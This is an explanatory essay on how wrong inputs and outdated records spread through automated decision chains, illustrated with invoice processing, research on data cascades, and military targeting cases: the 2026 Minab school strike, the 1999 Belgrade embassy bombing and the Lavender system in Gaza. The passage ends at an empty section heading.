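# How wrong inputs spread through automated decision chains, and why crises make them more dangerous

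## How a wrong input enters a decision chain and why it stays there

A decision chain is a sequence of stages in which each stage works on what the previous one passed on. Banks use such chains to pay bills, hospitals use them to sort scans, and armies use them to get from a satellite picture to a strike. Each stage may be an AI system, ordinary software, or a person with a checklist. Later stages don't have to go back to the raw material, which saves work but also means that an error at the first stage can reach the last one even if every later stage works correctly.

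A wrong input can stay in a decision chain even when every stage after the first does its job correctly. For example, an invoice for $400 might also show the year's total, $4,800, further down the page. A program that turns scanned pages into data records the total as the amount due. An approval program then confirms that the supplier is on the company's list, that the order number exists and that the amount is below $5,000, the level at which a manager has to review it. It approves the invoice, and the bank pays $4,800. At the end of the month, an accountant compares the company's ledger with the bank statement and finds that they agree, because both show $4,800.

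Such misreadings are common. *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), a test of software that extracts data from invoices and résumés, reports an accuracy of only 0.80 on bank account numbers. The software often confused the digit "0" with the letter "O". It also extracted extra values when an invoice had several "total amount" labels. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) argues that standard accuracy scores can hide errors in the few fields that matter to a business, and recommends also tracking the "false auto-approval rate". This is close to what engineers would call an escape rate, the share of wrong inputs that a check fails to catch.

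### Five ways an input goes wrong

A label is the category attached to a piece of data, such as "military site" or "live warning". The label can be wrong from the start even when the data is accurate. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of crystal measurements built by having a language model read published papers. The team audited 112 values that had already passed the database's own checks and found that 11 were the right number under the wrong component label.

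An outdated label was correct when someone made it but is wrong now because the facts have changed. For example, a supplier moves to another bank, and the old account number stays in the payment system. Outdated labels are hard to find by looking for mistakes because nobody made one. An outdated record also preceded the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

A misread signal arises when an instrument or program interprets its input incorrectly. Manoj and colleagues found an entry of 110 for a property of one crystal, but the source paper gave 15.5. In that paper, 110 denoted the direction along which the experimenters had cut their samples.

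Test data mistaken for live data is hard to catch because people write tests to look real. A sample invoice that enters the payment queue by mistake may have no errors in any field. Only the "test" tag distinguishes it from a real invoice, so if the tag is lost, checking the contents more closely will not help much.

Finally, data can get lost on entry. In the crystal database, 51 records lost the note of how far the crystal had been stretched, though the measured values survived. The software also turned "below 50 K" into exactly 50 K. A missing record is even harder to notice, because the remaining rows still look normal.

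### The data cascades study of 2021

Much of the vocabulary for these problems comes from a Google interview study that predates the current generation of AI agents. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews, held between May and July 2020, with 53 people who built AI for health care, farming, credit, wildlife protection and similar fields. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 the United States and 14 East or West Africa. The paper introduced the term "data cascades" for compounding events that begin with a data problem and cause harm later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a given project.

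The most common trigger of these cascades, at 54.7%, was contact with the physical world. For example, wind shifted a traffic camera, and a drop of oil blurred an image that the model then classified as cancer. Cascades of this kind also took the longest to surface, up to two or three years. In India, a team built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Patrollers disputed its predictions, and the team's data turned out to be missing most of the poaching attacks.

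The 92% should not be read as a rate for AI projects in general, because the study recruited interviewees partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and they reported on themselves. A "cascade" could also mean wasted money or an abandoned project, not only a harmful decision. Perhaps the more useful finding in *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* (Sambasivan, 2021) is that developers often had no clear indicator for detecting a cascade. They relied instead on the accuracy of the whole system, which reveals little about where a problem began.

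### Fresh and inherited errors

Finding where an error began requires separating the errors a stage makes from the errors it receives. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this for self-driving cars in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*. A "primary error" comes from a module's own failing, regardless of what earlier stages supplied, while erroneous input from an earlier stage triggers a "propagated error".

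The example has three stages: a camera takes a picture, a program detects objects in it, and another program works out where those objects are on the road. If the picture is sharp and the detector still misses a car, the miss is a fresh error. If fog spoils the picture and causes the detector to miss the car, the miss is inherited. The car then gets no correct position, which is also an inherited error. Fresh and inherited errors look the same in the log. Inheritance is also a matter of probability, since a bad picture makes a miss more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

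Pan and colleagues therefore estimate the split statistically. With a single module upstream, the rate of errors at a stage at time t is

λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α · exp(−β(t − tⱼ))

Here λ₀ is the constant rate of fresh errors. Each earlier upstream error, at time tⱼ, raises the error rate by α, and this increase then fades at rate β. The model was tested in a driving simulator, with injected faults that imitated snow, rain and fog. When the faults came in bursts, it predicted later errors clearly better than models that leave out inherited errors. When the faults were continuous, it had little advantage, because a steady flow of inherited errors is hard to tell from a higher rate of fresh ones.

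The fading term assumes that new data keeps arriving. A car's sensors supply it constantly, so one bad picture soon drops out of the calculation, which is the reason Pan and colleagues give for letting the effect decay. An entry in a ledger or a list of buildings isn't refreshed this way. Unless somebody updates the entry, β is in effect zero, and the error has as much effect after three years as on the first day.

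Errors made within a chain and errors in its first input also affect the result differently. Suppose five stages are each 95% accurate, their errors are independent, and any one error spoils the result. The chain is then right 0.95⁵ of the time, or about 77%, and engineers can raise that figure by improving any stage. If the first input is wrong, however, the result will be wrong even when every later stage is flawless, so improving those stages can't fix it. An auditor who scores each flawless stage against the input it received will also find no errors.

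A step's own errors can still be a larger problem than the ones it inherits. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI programs that review scientific papers, reports error rates for the chain of steps that produced its data. In one path through that chain, a late step had a weighted error rate of 31.41% when its input was clean and 47.45% when it was faulty. Yet only 15.73% of the late errors, counted in words, came from entries with faulty input, because faulty input was rare. Some of those errors would have occurred even with clean input. If the entries with faulty input were otherwise no harder than the rest, about a third of their errors were inherited, or some 5% of the total. A team with similar figures should repair the late step first.

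A wrong input stays in a decision chain partly because the chain doesn't pass on the information that later stages need to correct it. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, planted a wrong value at the first stage of a four-stage chain of AI agents solving arithmetic problems. The main model kept 36.8% of its fault-free accuracy when each stage saw only the previous stage's output, and 69.2% when the later stages could also see the original problem.

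Some chains also concentrate errors. Manoj and colleagues created a synthetic set of measurements in which 15% of the records were wrong, then looked at the twenty largest values, which a search for the best material would pick first. On average, 89% of those were errors. With 5% of the records wrong, the share was still 39%. The exact percentages depend on how the test was built, but large errors generally produce extreme values, so a stage that selects extreme values also selects those errors. A program that ranks contacts by threat or patients by urgency could do the same.

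### Independent and shared-source checks

The usual response to unreliable stages is to add checks, but how much a check helps depends on the evidence it uses. An independent check uses evidence other than the record being checked, while a shared-source check uses the same record, or a copy of it, and so repeats any error in it.

Suppose a company has three checks on its invoices, and each catches 80% of wrong amounts. If the checks miss different invoices at random, 0.8% of wrong amounts get past all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three compare the payment with the same faulty ledger entry, they can miss the same invoices. Then 20% get through, and the second and third checks add expense and confidence without catching any more errors.

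Most real arrangements fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose each of the three checks still catches 80% of wrong inputs, but half of what each one misses is invisible to all three because the ledger itself is wrong. If they miss the rest independently, together they let through about 10.1% of wrong inputs. Nearly all of those get through because of the ledger, so a fourth check of the same kind would barely reduce the total.

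| Three checks, each catching 80% of errors | Wrong invoices that get through, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All independent | 8 |
| Two share a source, one is independent | 40 |
| Half of each check's misses are common to all three | about 101 |
| All share one source | up to 200 |

Multiplying escape rates is therefore safe only when the checks miss errors independently. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) measured escape rates of 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% at successive checks in one chain of language-model agents. Multiplying these gives an expected survival rate of 10.6%, but 16.2% of the planted errors survived.

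Agreement between sources has the same weakness. If ten papers give a value and one contains a misprint, comparing it with the other nine exposes the error. But if several of them copied the misprint, the wrong value may be in the majority. Manoj and colleagues point out that no purely statistical method can then distinguish it from the correct value. Evidence of another type can help. In one of their papers, a formula from crystal physics linked three of the extracted constants. Two of them implied a value of about 103 for the third, but the database had 10.73. This comparison revealed a tenfold error without requiring a second paper.

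A banking error that did not involve AI illustrates both sorts of evidence. In April 2024, Citigroup meant to credit a customer's account with $280 but credited it with $81 trillion. According to Fortune (2025), citing a Financial Times report, a payments employee missed the error despite its size, and so did a second official assigned to check the transaction before processing. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the transaction was posted. The balances provided evidence that did not depend on anyone reading the transaction correctly.

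### What a crisis changes

The bank had hours to reverse that payment, and no funds left it, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025). A crisis leaves less time for each check and brings more cases at once, and these two effects multiply. If an office receives ten wrong inputs a day and has three independent checks that each catch 80%, about one error gets through every twelve or thirteen days. If a crisis brings twenty times the volume and leaves time for only one check, forty get through every day. The independent checks are likely to be dropped first, because fetching other evidence usually takes longer than looking at the screen again.

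People in a hurry are also tempted to leave an automated recommendation unchallenged. Automation bias is the tendency to accept such a recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

People in a crisis also expect danger, so they draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Suppose an attacker is ten times more likely than an airliner to produce a particular radar reading. A crew that believes one contact in a thousand is hostile should put the probability that this one is hostile at about 1%, while a crew that believes half of all contacts are hostile should put it at about 91%. Both crews have reasoned correctly from their beliefs. But if a crew's belief about danger came from an earlier false alarm, that error also affects how the crew interprets the new reading.

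A correct check can also fail to reach the person who acts. In October 2025 an AI security system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible gun. Tsui and Sottile's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* reports that armed police handcuffed and searched him, although school safety officials had quickly established that there was no weapon. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire*, human reviewers had found no threat, but the principal did not see that update and contacted the school's resource officer. The police department said its officers had responded proportionately to the information they had at the time.

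The officers could take the handcuffs off again, but when the last stage fires a missile, a correction that arrives ten minutes late is useless. A check can help only if it finishes before the launch.

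## The Minab school strike, 2026: an outdated record becomes a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible and pointed to outdated targeting data. The building had once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US databases still listed it as a military site years after it had become a school. The US military used AI heavily in the campaign, but people had written the record and left it unchanged.

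The Pentagon has not released its full inquiry, so most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. The main source is a Bloomberg investigation from September 2026, which other outlets have summarised.

The provincial governor, cited by Amnesty International, said the missiles hit at 10.45 a.m., an hour into the operation. A Minab resident said that at around 10, some fifteen minutes before the government closed all schools, staff had begun calling parents to collect their children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were still at the school and that three missiles hit the compound in quick succession, while Bloomberg reports that two hit the school and its grounds.

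Estimates of the death toll range from just over 150 to 182. Iranian authorities reported 156 deaths, a figure that *Schools Under Fire*, an article in the Health and Human Rights Journal, repeats. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Cohen's July 2026 CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Just Security reports at least 165 deaths, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports at least 175. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, cites Bloomberg's finding that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Airwars, a research group that records the names and ages of civilians killed in war, may have the best-documented count. An Associated Press reconstruction drew on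 that work and put the number of dead schoolchildren at more than 100, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

### How a naval building became a school

Satellite images clearly show that a wall was built between the Minab school and the base, although analysts date it slightly differently. The Washington Post, in a report that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also ran, found that the wall had been there since 2015 and that builders had added separate entrances by early 2016. Amnesty's analysis, cited by Air Force Times, dates the wall to between 2013 and 2016. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that by 2018 a commercial satellite image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The article comes from a partisan newsletter but gives one of the fuller summaries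 of Bloomberg's findings.

The school could be found without satellite imagery. It had a website and active social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

However, the school stood fewer than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported for Reuters that in May a US commander called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active Iranian cruise missile base. This is compatible with the satellite evidence, because a school can stand on former base land, next to a base still in use, without being part of that base.

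The label may have lasted partly because it was still largely right. If a record describes a whole compound as a military site and most of the compound remains one, a reviewer who looks for signs of military activity there will find them. The error concerns one building, and a reviewer will notice it only by checking that building separately.

### The note that never reached the database

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes at Minab and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops its targets, and the correction never reached the commanders. The Los Angeles Times reported this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its account. Bloomberg's sources also described the analyst's note.

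The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). It dates from the 1980s, and people still enter much of its data by hand. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of that work but is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, and in Syria in the mid-2010s some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

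If the two systems are not connected, an analyst who spots a playground has to record it in one, and then that analyst or a colleague has to change the entry in the other. Recording it can seem like the whole job. In the Minab case, the analyst had found the error and written it down, and the note presumably stayed in that tool, where anyone who opened it could see it.

Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but none updated the database. According to the New York Times, the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, a year after the commercial picture with the football pitch. If both dates are right, the military's own image may already have shown a school. Newer pictures would still have helped, but someone also had to look at them without assuming the label was correct. A reviewer who reads "naval facility" before glancing at the picture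 is making something close to a shared-source check, even though the picture itself is independent evidence.

### The checks before the strike

Former military leaders told Albergotti (2026), for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that Minab was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. The compound had probably been on a list that US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, keeps and that military lawyers examine. They said the building would have come off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. But a lawyer who reads "naval facility" can give sound advice about a naval facility and still approve an attack on a school, so the legal review may have passed on the error in the record.

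In the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers would normally recheck each target. If they noticed an anomaly, they could send the target to computer-vision software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so at Minab. The order of these steps was a weakness because the software that was best at detecting change was used only after a person had noticed something odd, and a person with one image and a familiar label had little reason to.

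A formal process called target vetting also checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is still unclear whether it started formal vetting.

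The Pentagon had meanwhile cut back its civilian-harm staff, who assess how an attack could affect people who live, work or study nearby. Bloomberg's sources said that under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department reduced these staff by about 90%, and the team at Central Command went from ten people to one. According to Erfan, no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. We can't know whether a larger team would have caught the error, but a search for civilians near the target would probably have found the school, which had a website.

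The most damaging account comes from CNN's sources. They said databases contained warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, but senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes anyway, including the one that hit the school. Two of the sources told Cohen the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

If that is right, the commanders knew that their information was old, but not necessarily that it was wrong. A warning about age is easy to set aside because most old records of fixed sites are still accurate, since naval bases seldom move. When many targets carry the same warning, it also does little to identify the one that has changed. To act on it, somebody would have had to get a new image or run a search for every target with the warning, which would have taken the time the commanders were trying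 to save.

### What Maven did in the campaign

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains. In Iran, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Users can also plan strikes in the program, which can suggest and rank targets and help choose munitions and calculate fuel needs.

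Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, runs inside Maven, but accounts of its job differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarising documents. The New York Times' sources, quoted by Futurism, said it worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. For the school, heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in the selection. That fits with Minab being a fixed site on an old list, since the military has mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets.

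The pace of the strikes is better documented. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. The count passed 3,000 within days and 13,000 within 38 days. Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 US strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary that cites Reuters. Staff used Maven to build and vet proposed target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours.

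### The dispute over AI's role

Within days of the strike, many critics blamed AI. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, disagreed. They blamed the people who gather intelligence and analyse satellite photographs for the target lists. These people overlooked the changes in the images and either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it. According to the article, AI would probably not have made that mistake, because it can process far more material than a human-led system. A closer look at the imagery or a simple internet search could have prevented the attack. Officials who spoke to the New York Times also called the strike "human error".

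This argument is strong on the kind of target Minab was, but its claim about what AI could have done is harder to judge. The article appeared on 18 March, less than three weeks after the strike and before the investigators had submitted a report. According to later accounts, at least one human analyst did recognise the school, which changes one of the article's premises. The failure after that was in the connection between two systems. An AI model reading only the official database would have found the same wrong label as everybody else. A model with access to the analyst's tool or the web might well have found the school, but only if someone had set it to look.

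Accounts of the Pentagon inquiry published in September, based on what officials involved in the unreleased review told Bloomberg, give AI a larger share of the blame. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, lists outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The officials described reliance on AI as one of several failures in a cascade, which some headlines reduced to the claim that the Pentagon blamed AI.

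Some staff at Central Command reportedly thought that Maven would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it flagged nothing for Minab. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has since added functions for flagging such problems. The software may have done everything its makers promised while its users relied on it for a check that it did not perform. That would be worse than having no check, because people who believe a program checks for old data have less reason to look for it themselves.

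The September accounts are therefore easier to reconcile with Semafor's than they seem. Semafor's sources described what AI could have caught if someone had given it the task, while Bloomberg's described what people assumed AI was already catching.

Others see the strike as an old kind of failure to which AI added speed. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares Minab to two earlier US strikes in Afghanistan. One hit a medical facility in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in August 2021 after US forces misidentified them. These precedents support the claim that the military made such mistakes long before this war. The evidence that AI added speed is the strike count and the officials' statements about how little time the staff had.

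Years of neglect had fixed the share of wrong labels before the war began, so AI did not make the records worse. But software that cuts hours of work to minutes raises the number of targets. If people use the saved time to strike more targets instead of checking them, the escape rate also rises, and the two increases multiply, as in any crisis.

This third view seems to fit the evidence best, but it is weakest in explaining what drove the pace. The US leadership ordered an extensive assault in the final days of February, and commanders might have rushed their target lists even without Maven. They could hardly have prepared as many targets without it, though, so the software accounts for at least part of the increase.

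If commanders set aside explicit warnings that their data was old, as CNN reported, they could also have set aside an alert from an AI system that caught the error. Maven's record so far also gives little reason to expect that AI would have caught it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that AI caused them, because the number of strikes and the rules for protecting civilians also changed.

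Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran Project Maven, has criticized both the people and the tools. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had nearly died out as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017, he said, he could barely find people to do the work. He also warned Semafor about the danger of "short-circuiting critical human review". A shortage of trained targeters increases that danger, because an office with too few experts has more reason to rely on the software and fewer people who can tell when it is wrong.

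### The unpublished inquiry

After a strike, the US military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two, which establish whether the weapon hit its intended target and what it damaged, were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts review all the imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always immediately follows a noteworthy strike. But a US official told CNN that a separate investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace it.

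That general submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. The same US official attributed the delay to the need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers. CNN's other sources said Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned in interviews and let only a handful of officers see it. US forces were still striking Iran, and commanders who could have used the findings to avoid a similar mistake had no access to them. Other entries in the same database may be just as old.

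In a letter of 13 July, released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), senators demanded the complete report and an unclassified version by 20 July. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections of 3 November at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. Two weeks after the vote, in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) still relied on the "available evidence" to judge whether the attack broke the laws of war.

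### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

An earlier American targeting mistake has a much fuller official explanation. On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, a US B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and injuring about twenty. No AI was involved. Eleven weeks later, on 22 July, CIA director George Tenet publicly explained the mistake to the House intelligence committee. His account needs some caution, because he was describing his own agency's error and the Chinese government has never accepted that the bombing was an accident, but it is unusually specific about each step.

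The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, an agency that dealt in arms. It had the right street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but needed the building's coordinates. In April an intelligence officer looked for the address on two commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate's building or the embassy's current location.

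The officer then turned to "intersection" and "resection", methods that soldiers learn for fixing the position of a distant object from points they already know. They work well enough for a hill or a radio mast but can't reliably locate a street address, because house numbers aren't evenly spaced. Tenet told the committee that nobody should use them to aim bombs. The officer's calculation led to the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

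Up to this point the error was new, and the later reviews should have caught it. Before approving a target, the military searched its databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected places nearby. China had moved its embassy to that part of the city in 1996, and American diplomats had visited the new building, but no one had entered the new location in the targeting databases. The search therefore found no protected site near the target, although the target itself was one. Checking several databases did not help, since all of them still listed the embassy at its old address across the river.

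The other reason was that some of the reviews were circular. An imagery analyst had entered the target's details into a database, using the position that the CIA supplied. Later reviewers checked the coordinates on the target sheet against that database and found that they matched, because both came from the same mistaken calculation. Tenet called the process circular and said it had left the agencies vulnerable to a single database failure.

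Before the attack, one intelligence officer suspected that the building was not the directorate's headquarters, but did not guess that it was an embassy. The officer raised the matter with colleagues and with the military staff in Europe who were preparing the strike, but these conversations stayed at working level. The officer tried again shortly before the bombing, but the attack went ahead. According to Tenet, senior managers who might have been able to stop it never learned of the problem. In 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer over the affair and reprimanded six others.

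In Belgrade, a bad calculation selected the target, and the outdated embassy address then defeated the check that should have exposed the error. At Minab, the outdated label caused both the wrong selection and the failed check, because a building listed in the database as a naval facility is a candidate for attack and will not turn up in a search for nearby schools.

The two errors also differed in the evidence that could have corrected them. Tenet said that satellite pictures of the embassy showed no flag, seal or other mark of a diplomatic building, so looking at them again would probably have changed nothing. Somebody had to ask a diplomat, or anyone else who knew the neighbourhood. At Minab the pictures showed a playground, so another look at them could have exposed the error, as could a web search. The Minab error was therefore easier to catch, at least in theory.

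In both cases, someone inside the system had also noticed that something was wrong, but the entry that others relied on stayed the same. The Belgrade officer made telephone calls, which didn't change the target sheet. The Minab analyst left a written note, which lasted longer than a call but was in a tool that the planners didn't use. The note didn't reach them in almost seven years, so a lack of time can't explain the failure.

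The Belgrade bombing is also a reason not to blame speed too much. The embassy was the only target the CIA itself proposed in that campaign, and about three weeks passed between the map work and the attack. The error still went unnoticed because the extra reviews relied on the same data. Since then, forces have become able to act on many more targets before anyone finds out that one of the records is wrong. NATO struck some 900 targets in the 78 days of the Kosovo campaign, fewer than the United States struck in Iran in the first 24 hours.

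## The Lavender system in Gaza: errors in the labels behind a target list

The faulty record at Minab described one building. A wrong label can spread further when it is used to train a program that rates other people by their resemblance to the labelled examples. Israeli intelligence officers have described errors of this kind in Lavender, a system that reportedly rated how likely each resident of Gaza was to be a militant. The Israeli military denies that Lavender makes such ratings.

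The main account is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation that the sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call released on 3 April 2024. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders can't fully check the officers' claims unless the military opens its systems.

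### From known militants to a strike

According to the officers, the army gave Lavender data on people it already considered members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software looked for characteristics these people shared, then gave almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a rating from 1 to 100. Anyone above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the list had about 37,000 names.

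An officer briefly checked each name. Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", then followed the listed people and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The air force bombed the homes, usually at night. Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Another source said this limit went up and down.

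In earlier wars, an officer had to cross-check the evidence against each person, find that person's address and establish when the person was at home. This was feasible for a few dozen senior commanders. After 7 October, the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank, but it had not routinely tracked junior members.

Politicians also wanted more targets. In the +972 opinion article *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) retells an exchange from the Israeli newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice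 as many as in the 51-day war of 2014. The total covers every kind of target, so it doesn't show how many came from Lavender.

### How a wrong label becomes someone else's score

Lavender probably uses "positive-unlabelled learning". Human Rights Watch (2024) found this method in a presentation from February 2023, in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or a closely related system. The training data for this method contains some people labelled "militant" and a much larger unlabelled group. The program works out what distinguishes the labelled group and ranks everyone else by similarity to it. It treats the "militant" labels as correct and has no confirmed civilians to compare that group with.

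A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The source said the training examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants.

An example with invented numbers shows the possible effect. Suppose 1% of militants and 1% of all residents regularly phone a civil defence station, so the habit is no evidence of being a militant. Now suppose civil defence workers make up a tenth of the "militant" examples, and 90% of them phone the station. The share of examples with the habit rises to 9.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%). A simple scoring program would then rate people with this habit as about ten times as likely to be militants. It would raise the score of a nurse who calls the station about patients, although nobody ever labelled her. Her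 wrong score is an inherited error, because the program correctly measured her similarity to the examples.

More data would not correct a loose definition, because it pushes the scores in the same direction each time, whereas random labelling mistakes partly cancel out. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found the same problem in a civilian collection of 400,000 labelled documents, where the errors came from categories whose boundaries nobody had specified. Models trained on the collection learned the wrong convention and were confident in it, so software that looks for disagreement between a model and its labels could not establish the error rate, and human reviewers had to do it.

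The definition of "Hamas operative" was also vague. One of Abraham's sources asked whether it included someone who helps Hamas without a salary, or someone who has left the group. For someone who has left, the label is outdated.

The meaning of the characteristics may have changed too. According to The Jerusalem Post, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, frequent changes of address or phone number could raise a person's score. On 13 October 2023 Israel ordered more than a million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes. Moving house may have been a useful clue before the war, but ordinary families were now moving on military orders. It isn't publicly known whether anyone adjusted the scores for this.

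### What the 10% error rate covers

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They judged about 90% of the selections correct, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists, according to Abraham.

On an illustrative list of 10,000 people, an error rate of 10% means 1,000 wrong names. If the sample behind that rate contained 300 people, the 95% margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points either way, or between roughly 660 and 1,340 wrong names.

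A larger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", but elsewhere treats the 10% as people who were not in its military wing. These standards differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government. If the staff used the same loose definition as the training data, they would have counted a civil defence worker as correct. The sample would then have been a shared-source check, and the real error rate would have been higher than 10%.

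### How the threshold changes the number of wrong names

An error rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at a lower one. The people with the highest scores most resemble the known militants. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble them less, from a population in which civilians vastly outnumber militants. The 1,000 wrong names above are only about 0.04% of Gaza's residents, so a program can classify nearly every civilian correctly and still produce a list on which one name in ten is wrong.

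In the table below, only the 10% in the first row comes from the reporting. The other figures are invented to show the pattern.

| Threshold | Names on the list | Wrong names | Share of list that is wrong | Share of newly added names that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 20,000 | 5,000 | 25% | 40% |
| 70 | 35,000 | 15,500 | 44% | 70% |

Lowering the cutoff score from 90 to 80 doubles the length of the list but multiplies the number of wrong names by five. An officer who still relies on the old sample would expect 2,000 wrong names when there are actually 5,000.

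The officers said the threshold did move. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. When the army defined operatives more broadly, the list filled up with police officers and civil defence staff. Another source added some 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. So the pressure to lower the threshold was greatest when the strongest candidates had run out.

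A higher threshold would have removed many doubtful names, but not necessarily those that came from bad training labels. If the training data labels some civil defence workers as militants, other civil defence workers may score very high. Raising the threshold could then keep them on the list while removing militants with less typical habits.

### Twenty seconds per name

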